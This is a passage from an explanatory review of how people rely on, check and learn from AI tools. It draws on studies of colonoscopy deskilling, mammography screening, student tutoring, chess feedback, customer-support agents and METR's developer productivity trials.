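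People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define more broadly than usual, as intentionally neglecting to check AI output. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75 percent but did not significantly affect decisions about the correct posts. A second experiment with 160 retail workers found the same links, and years of retail experience made no significant difference to complacency. These analyses compared people by how accountable they felt rather than by which instructions they had received, so other differences between people may explain part of the result. Two of the four posts in the first experiment were wrong, so it did not test how people treat rare errors.

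### Do reminders to check wear off?

Cognitive forcing tries to restore checking by making people stop and think, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, Sander de Jong suggests that such prompts may lose their effect as people learn to respond without thinking. De Jong bases this conjecture on an analogy with warning fatigue, the tendency to dismiss repeated alerts automatically, and doesn't measure a decline.

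The analogy has some support. De Jong cites a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues (2015), which found that people habituate less to computer warnings if the warnings' appearance keeps changing. But a reflection prompt requires more than a click, so people might take longer to start answering it automatically. They might also have a stronger reason to get around it, because it takes more time on every decision. How much people benefit from the prompts also varies. De Jong describes earlier work in which cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and in which participants engaged with it when they felt able to solve the problem themselves.

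Permission requests from AI agents are a closer comparison than computer warnings. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Both findings rely on people's memories of their own behaviour, and 16 people is a very small sample. The findings make de Jong's conjecture more plausible, but they don't show how quickly a reflection prompt would lose its effect.

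If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, one remedy is to show fewer. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, which lets users approve a bounded set of actions once and prompts them again only when the agent goes beyond that set. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. They used it for only nine tasks, so some of that preference may have been due to novelty, and they may eventually approve the rarer prompts without reading them too.

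Another remedy is to make checking easier, which by the rule above makes it worthwhile at lower error rates. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents faster, with no overall loss of accuracy, when they also saw either relevant passages to check the answers against or a language model's explanation. But the explanation was itself AI output that needed checking. It also recommended a verdict, and some people missed errors because they relied on it.

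Employers can also send people only the cases where the AI is unsure, so that errors are no longer rare among the cases people see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5 points, which was not significant, on those it had got wrong. Even with errors this common, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

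## Do people gain or lose skill when they work with AI for months?

A doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan without checking it gives up a chance to practise. Over months, this could make doctors worse at reading scans on their own. Such a loss of unaided ability, caused by working with assistance, is called deskilling. But an AI also gives users a steady supply of answers to compare with their own, which may help them learn.

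Working with AI can change three kinds of ability, not always in the same direction:

- Unaided skill is how well someone does the task without the AI.
- Skill at using the AI includes knowing when to consult it, what to ask and when to overrule it.
- Unique human knowledge is what a person knows that the AI doesn't.

After a year with an AI, a radiologist might be worse at reading scans alone, better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, and as good as ever at recognising a rare condition that the AI always misses. Studies of long-term use rarely measure any of these skills. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, Sander de Jong points out that researchers who tracked trust and reliance over time measured whether people relied on the AI appropriately, but not whether they could still reason independently.

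Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where the same doctors often work with AI for some patients and without it for others.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection uses AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

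Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

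Before they started using AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). After they started, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it (22.4 percent), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues also report the fall as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that didn't. They were 226/569 = 0.40 before the AI and 145/503 = 0.29 after. The odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds, or 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, it was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). That ratio would lower a 28.4 percent detection rate to roughly 21.5 percent. Differences in patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms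 therefore don't explain the fall.

The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). They also found eight cancers, compared with six before. The fall therefore seems to have been mainly in less dangerous adenomas, but advanced ones were so rare that the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

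### Did the AI cause the fall?

The random switching makes AI days comparable with AI-free days in the same months, but it doesn't make the two periods behind the six-point fall comparable. No centre carried on without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, adds that it isn't clear whether all the patients in the later AI-free group were randomised.

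The mix of patients did change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of these colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting days with and without AI. The later AI-free group had more men (45 percent, up from 38), which should have raised detection, but its median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Zhou thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain.

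The endoscopists may also have worked faster, which could make them miss more adenomas even if they recognised them as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out.

Most of the fall happened at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, where the rate fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. It fell by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell furthest at those two centres, but it can't easily explain a fall in the average of all four.

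Detection was also low on days with AI, at 25.3 percent. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. Adding that to the 22.4 percent on AI-free days would give about 30 percent. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, one would expect low rates on both kinds of day. A general loss of vigilance would have the same effect, so the rate on AI days doesn't show which explanation is right.

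The AI seems to have raised detection by 2.9 points compared with AI-free days in the same months, but both rates were lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may therefore have exaggerated AI's benefit, if the endoscopists in them had also got worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI before.

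Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. An endoscopist could probably break the habit of waiting for a box to appear on the screen much faster than they could relearn what an adenoma looks like.

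van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that the endoscopists may have reallocated their skills. With an AI watching for polyps, they might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In that case, a lower detection rate without AI would be only part of the picture. van de Sande and colleagues still consider the change unsafe if a hospital doesn't keep up the skills that its doctors need when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off.

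In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

### Later colonoscopy studies found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial followed endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three clinics. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results.

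| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. "Inexperienced" means 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies.*

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the inexperienced group and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced group, so the inexperienced group's rate of 36.3 percent may not reflect learning. Both intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The ratios aren't adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced group's patients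 were older in the last phase and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely and could hide some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, think timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes people less vigilant for as long as they keep using it, and the effect fades when they stop, both results could be right. The different measures might also matter, because a count of polyps of at least 5 millimetres would miss a decline in finding smaller ones.

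The Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI either. For the inexperienced endoscopists, an average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. They might have improved over that time without AI, so a result of "no change" could hide a loss. But Pedersen and colleagues found that time since the start of the study had no significant effect on detection. A bigger problem may be that three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

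A Japanese hospital provides the longest follow-up. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed endoscopists for three years in a unit with AI in half of its rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent got better even without the AI, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. (The editorial also states that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.)

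The patients in the rooms with and without AI may have been less similar than they looked. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The group thinks unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely cause, since the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across and a doctor would hardly need AI to see them. But if sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, they could also have helped keep detection high there, which would weaken the evidence against deskilling.

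Doctors who train with AI from the start might learn more than those who start using it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. The study covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile polyps, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5 percent compared with 7.1).

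Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The result is less certain than it looks from the 6,000 patients, because the study compares three doctors with three others, and nobody assigned them to their training at random. Detection rates among trainees range from 14 to 36 percent in earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, so one unusually observant doctor in the AI-trained group could account for the whole difference.

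### What a test without the AI can't show

A hospital could switch off its AI for a day and see how well its doctors manage. This would show the unaided baseline on that day, which is useful to know in case the AI breaks down. It wouldn't show what the AI had done to the doctors' skill, because that depends on how good they would have been on the same day if they had never used it:

effect on skill = unaided score after using AI − unaided score on the same date without ever having used it

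Nobody can observe the same person's score both after months of working with AI and after the same months without it. A before-and-after study uses the person's earlier score in place of the missing score without AI, which works only if their score would have stayed the same over those months without AI.

| | Unaided score a year ago | Unaided score now | Unaided score now if they had never used AI | Before-and-after change | Real effect of AI |
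|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 60 | 68 | 75 | +8 | −7 |
| Expert with harder cases than last year | 80 | 74 | 74 | −6 | 0 |

*Invented scores out of 100.*

The trainee seems to have learned from the AI but is less skilled than ordinary practice would have made them. The inexperienced Norwegians could be in the same position. The expert seems to have lost skill but has only been given harder work, which could also be true of the Polish endoscopists.

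People who lose access to an AI also have to adjust to working without it, unlike people who never used one. A driver who has followed a satnav for years may get lost on the first day without it but manage well after a week of reading road signs. A test on the first day would count all of that difficulty as lost skill. People who work with an AI may also get a different amount of practice from those who work without one. If the AI lets a doctor see twice as many patients, the doctor may practise less on each one but see more unusual cases.

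### Students who practised with a chatbot

It is easier to estimate how people would have scored without AI in a randomised experiment, because a comparison group never gets it. Bastani and colleagues ran one in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes. In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A second group used a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and a third practised without a chatbot.

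| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | about the same |

*Results as reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.*

If students who practised without AI scored 60 out of 100 on the test, those who practised with the plain chatbot would score about 50. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. A student who asks for the solution gets the problem right without working out how to solve it. Students with the tutor version largely avoided this harm, but they did no better on the test than students without AI, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

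A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were a success. Students who used AI also overestimated how well they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies, but it concerns a different kind of loss. The students were learning new material, so the plain chatbot kept them from gaining a skill, whereas deskilling would mean losing one they already had. The experiment also involved only six hours of teaching, so it can't show whether the students would have caught up, or changed how they used the chatbot, over a whole school year. Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, but the problem remains because more reliable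 answers are at least as tempting to copy.

### Chess players who chose whether to get feedback

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to use AI, and those who use it to learn may be the ones who would have improved anyway. Riedl and Bogert studied this in *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024, revised 2026), using more than five years of data on 52,000 players from the chess website Lichess. After a game, players can ask an AI to analyse it for free, and the AI rates every move and gives the best alternative. Since this feedback comes only after the game, players still have to work out all their moves themselves.

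Only 29 percent of players used the analysis tool on any of their first 50 games. The average was 1.2 games analysed, though one player analysed 49.

Players who used the feedback did improve more. But suppose that keen players gain 50 rating points a year whether or not they analyse their games, while casual players gain 10. If the keen players do most of the analysing, the AI will look effective even if it teaches nobody anything. Riedl and Bogert dealt with this by modelling each player's decision to seek feedback and then allowing for it when they estimated improvement. Once they did, the AI feedback had no effect on learning on average. (The method relies on finding something that makes players more or less likely to seek feedback but doesn't affect their improvement in any other way, which is hard to prove.)

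Some players may have learned even though the average effect was zero. Stronger players used the feedback more often and more productively, so access to the AI widened the gap between strong and weak players. This resembles the Japanese result, where only the endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Riedl and Bogert argue that people have to confront their failures to learn from feedback, and that many prefer to look back at their successes.

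A company would have the same problem if it compared employees who use AI a lot with those who rarely do. If the keenest employees adopt it first, they may well be better at their jobs a year later, but the company couldn't attribute that to the AI. According to Riedl and Bogert, experiments that assign people to use AI can show how it affects those people, but not what happens when everyone chooses for themselves.

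### Getting better at using the AI

People can also become more skilled at working with an AI while their unaided skill stays the same or declines. In the three-week study by Long and colleagues, for example, the writers who took part needed about four sessions to learn which of the system's features were useful. van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

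Experience in a job doesn't automatically make someone good at using AI for it. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these endoscopists may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. De Jong describes a similar result among physicians, whose diagnostic reasoning didn't improve when they had access to a language model, even though the model did better than they did. Earlier work by Jussupow and colleagues, cited by Riedl and Bogert, found that only people who had developed ways of questioning the AI's output benefited from it.

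To use an AI well, people also need to know when they themselves are likely to be wrong. De Jong cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most participants sent only one prompt. People who overestimate how well they do with an AI have little reason to learn to use it better.

### Losing the knowledge that the AI lacks

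A person's unaided skill can improve while they become less useful to the team. In the invented example below, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases, and the AI gets 80 right. After months of working with the AI, the person has learned to answer more like it.

| | Before | After some months |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI also right | 58 | 72 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Person right in total | 70 | 76 |
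| Cases that at least one of them gets right | 92 | 84 |

The person is now six points more accurate alone, but knows the answer to only 4 of the 20 cases that the AI gets wrong. The team can therefore get at most 84 cases right, down from 92, even if it always picks the better of the two answers. An ordinary test of unaided skill would show this change as an improvement.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation, and found that people's choices became more alike when they received AI advice. Each person was more accurate but had less unique human knowledge.

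The loss matters more when an organisation combines several people's judgments. A majority vote among five doctors will often correct their mistakes if they make different ones, but not if all five have picked up the same mistake from the AI. In simulations based on their experimental data, Fügener and colleagues found that groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice for each person helped both the individuals and the groups.

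The experiments measured how advice changes people's answers. They don't establish that people forget what they knew. Someone who gives up a correct answer because the AI disagrees may still remember it the next day. Some of the change may last, since participants' initial estimates in the study by Lee and colleagues moved towards the AI's, although part of that movement was probably useful learning.

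The chess data cover a much longer period. Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the website as natural experiments and found that AI feedback made players more alike, as they narrowed their repertoires and converged on common strategies. In chess this may do little harm, because the AI is far stronger than any human and the players may have dropped bad moves. It would do more harm in a job where the AI misses things that workers can see, as the forecasting system did at the bakery chain that Schmitt and colleagues studied.

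To detect this kind of loss, an employer would need to test people on many cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is 95 percent accurate, a test of 100 ordinary cases would include only about five such errors. A doctor who went from recognising four of the five to recognising one would lose only three points, and could easily make those up on the other 95 cases.

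## Do gains found in trials survive routine use?

A hospital or company usually decides whether to buy an AI system after seeing a trial, but it takes years to find out whether the gain lasts. If the later result is different, changes in people's reliance and skill are only one possible reason. The supplier may have improved the tool, the cases at work may differ from those in the trial, and people may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching or that a mistake will harm nobody. In medicine, customer support and software, early results were sometimes too high and sometimes too low compared with later ones.

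### The first computer aids for reading mammograms

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. CAD software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, government health insurance covered it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 percent of mammograms.

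Some of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists read old images whose outcomes the researchers know. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. Radiologists had originally judged all the mammograms clear, but 31 of the women were found to have cancer before their next screening. With computer-aided detection, the 19 radiologists identified 42.1 percent of these cancers, compared with 32.2 percent without it. They also recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy women for further tests, compared with 16.9 percent without it.

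That trade-off looks fair when a quarter of the women have cancer, but much worse in ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

| | In the reader study | In screening, if 5 women in 1,000 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found per 1,000 readings | 25 | 0.5 |
| Extra healthy women recalled per 1,000 readings | 52 | 69 |
| Extra false recalls for each extra cancer | 2 | about 140 |

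*The last column assumes that CAD changes detection and recall by as many percentage points as in the reader study.*

Results from routine practice were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues compared community clinics in the United States between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used CAD. In a 2011 study, they found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women without finding more cancers or finding them at an earlier stage. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD and also found no improvement.

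By then CAD had been in use for more than a decade, so a lack of practice is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. The difference in cases probably explains much of them. The trial setting may have contributed too, since a radiologist who knows that a test set contains many cancers will take the software's marks more seriously. But the studies of routine use were observational, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't.

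The choice of comparison also affected how good CAD looked. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes a systematic review in which adding CAD to a single radiologist raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) in most studies. But one radiologist with CAD did no better than two radiologists without it, and many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram.

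Reader studies also can't reliably distinguish a tool that will work in practice from one that won't. In a later CAD study, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, breast radiologists' sensitivity rose from 81 to 84 percent with the software, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. *ESR Essentials* describes a reader study of a modern AI system in which sensitivity rose from 83 to 86 percent. The gains are about the same size, but modern AI has done much better than CAD in actual screening.

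### MASAI and modern AI in breast screening

The main evidence for modern AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden's screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the AI's marks to help them.

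*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had a 44 percent lower reading workload. The benefit didn't fade during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Given the final averages, the rates among the remaining women must have been roughly 7 and 5, but this group is too small to show that the benefit grew.

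Finding more cancers does little good if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These results took longer, and Gommers and colleagues published them in January 2026. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

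These figures imply that there was about one fewer interval cancer for every six or seven extra cancers found at screening. The others might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. But the 29 percent rise in detection alone would overstate how many cancers the AI kept from surfacing between screenings.

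The MASAI trial doesn't establish complementarity, because nobody measured how the AI alone would have done on the same women. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, uses the trial to illustrate the difference between comparing two workflows and comparing a team with its members. The control group also had two radiologists per mammogram, a harder standard than one. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports sensitivity of 63.7 percent for the first reader and 73.9 percent for double reading in a Danish screening population. MASAI still made the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to replace double reading.

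Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. One radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0 to 9 percent more), while the AI alone found 2 percent fewer (95% interval 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more). This is closer to evidence of complementarity, but accuracy also depends on how many healthy women are recalled, and calculating a complementarity gap would require comparing those numbers too.

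So far, the gains from modern AI have carried over into routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM's detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. Both increases in detection are about 17 percent, which is less than MASAI's 29 percent but well within its margin of error (9 to 51 percent). Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the clinics may account for part of the gains.

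The tool has also changed since the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of the AI Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would so send more of these cancers to two radiologists. It was no better at flagging the cancers that radiologists had missed, giving the highest score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 percent for version 1.7. Heydari points out that how years of reading with AI will affect radiologists' own ability remains a separate question.

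### Colonoscopy gains may depend on who is holding the camera

AI for colonoscopy also did well in randomised trials, but its gains have been less consistent in later use. At the four Polish centres that Budzyń and colleagues studied, the gain was 2.9 percentage points, well below the average of 8.1 in the trials.

Experience may explain part of the difference, since the AI helped only the inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues. Those endoscopists gained 7.6 points, close to the trials' average, though the study counted polyps rather than adenomas. A clinic with mostly senior staff might gain much less than a trial that included many juniors, even if nobody's behaviour changed over time. Endoscopists in a trial also know when the AI is on, and may search more carefully because researchers are testing it.

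The Polish and Norwegian clinics were research sites, so they are an imperfect test of routine use. These results give reason to doubt that every clinic will gain 8 points, but we can't tell from them how much of the shortfall comes from the doctors, the patients or the trial setting.

### Customer support staff who kept their gains

In customer support, the average gain appeared quickly and lasted. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 human support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat for a large American software company. An AI based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore.

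The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how much each agent's output changed after getting the tool with how much output changed over the same months among agents who didn't have it. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a busy tax season. Managers chose who got the tool first, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

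Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was large in the first month, grew slightly in the second, and then stayed about the same until the end of the data. A one-month trial would have estimated the average gain almost correctly.

A study of only the first few days would have been much less accurate for new staff, because it would have missed most of the benefit. New agents resolved about 1.8 problems per hour at first, with or without the tool. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. Agents were not randomly assigned to these groups, but those who received the tool in their fifth month also began to improve faster from then on.

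Experienced staff gained little. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while those in the top fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. An experiment that recruited only novices would therefore have overestimated the benefit for a company whose staff stay for years. The tool may have stayed useful at this company partly because new people kept arriving. Industry estimates suggest that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year.

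The mix of questions mattered less. The AI shortened chats by about 10 percent on the most common topics, 14 percent on moderately rare ones and 11 percent on the rarest. A trial that used only common questions would have somewhat underestimated the overall reduction.

#### What happened when the AI went down

Agents' reliance on the AI kept rising after the average gain had levelled off. On average, they followed 38 percent of its suggestions, either copying the text or typing something very similar. The third of agents who followed the fewest at first used less than 20 percent, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. Agents with over a year's experience also started lower than newcomers and caught up within five months. Individual agents followed more suggestions over time, so the increase didn't come only from sceptics leaving.

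Agents who followed more of the AI's suggestions in their first month gained more, nearly 25 percent in the top fifth compared with 10 percent in the bottom fifth. Following the suggestions may have helped, or agents may have followed them more when the suggestions suited their work. The best agents also followed more of them over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on the AI too much because an adequate reply was always at hand.

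Occasional outages tested whether agents had learned anything from the AI. When it stopped working for a few minutes or hours, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had it. The improvement was small if the outage came after one month of use, but clear after three. Agents who had followed many suggestions kept their speed during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement.

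The outage results are good evidence that agents learned from the AI, though the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare and may have coincided with different kinds of questions. Chat length also doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem. Improvements to the tool are less likely to explain the lasting gains, since agents who started with a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one.

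The result is about augmentation, because the AI never answered customers alone, and it may not apply to other kinds of support. In a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI improved agents' conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Chats at the American company lasted 40 minutes on average and mostly involved diagnosing technical faults, so agents there had more to gain from seeing how their best colleagues did it.

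### Programmers who were slower with AI

Early experiments on programming tended to find large gains. In one laboratory study, developers finished a simple web server 56 percent faster with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether this would hold for people doing their usual work. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

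Developers in the study took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. People rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have no direct way to notice that it is slowing them down.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. The developers worked on large projects they knew very well, and the AI often lacked knowledge that no one had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well.

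One dispute about this result is whether the developers had enough practice. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used in the study. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. But the average developer did only eight or nine AI tasks, so the results for later tasks depend on the few who did more.

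The evidence beyond 50 hours of Cursor use comes from two developers. The first was faster with AI, and the estimate for this group was initially a speedup of about 25 percent. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them reduced the estimate to about zero. Becker and colleagues also note that a speedup among experienced users could be misleading if those users had become slower at working without AI. The study is therefore good evidence about fairly new Cursor users on projects they knew well, but it can't show what effect several hundred hours of practice would have had.

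### When developers don't want to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the results had moved towards a speedup.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
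| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, those from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*A negative number means that tasks took less time.*

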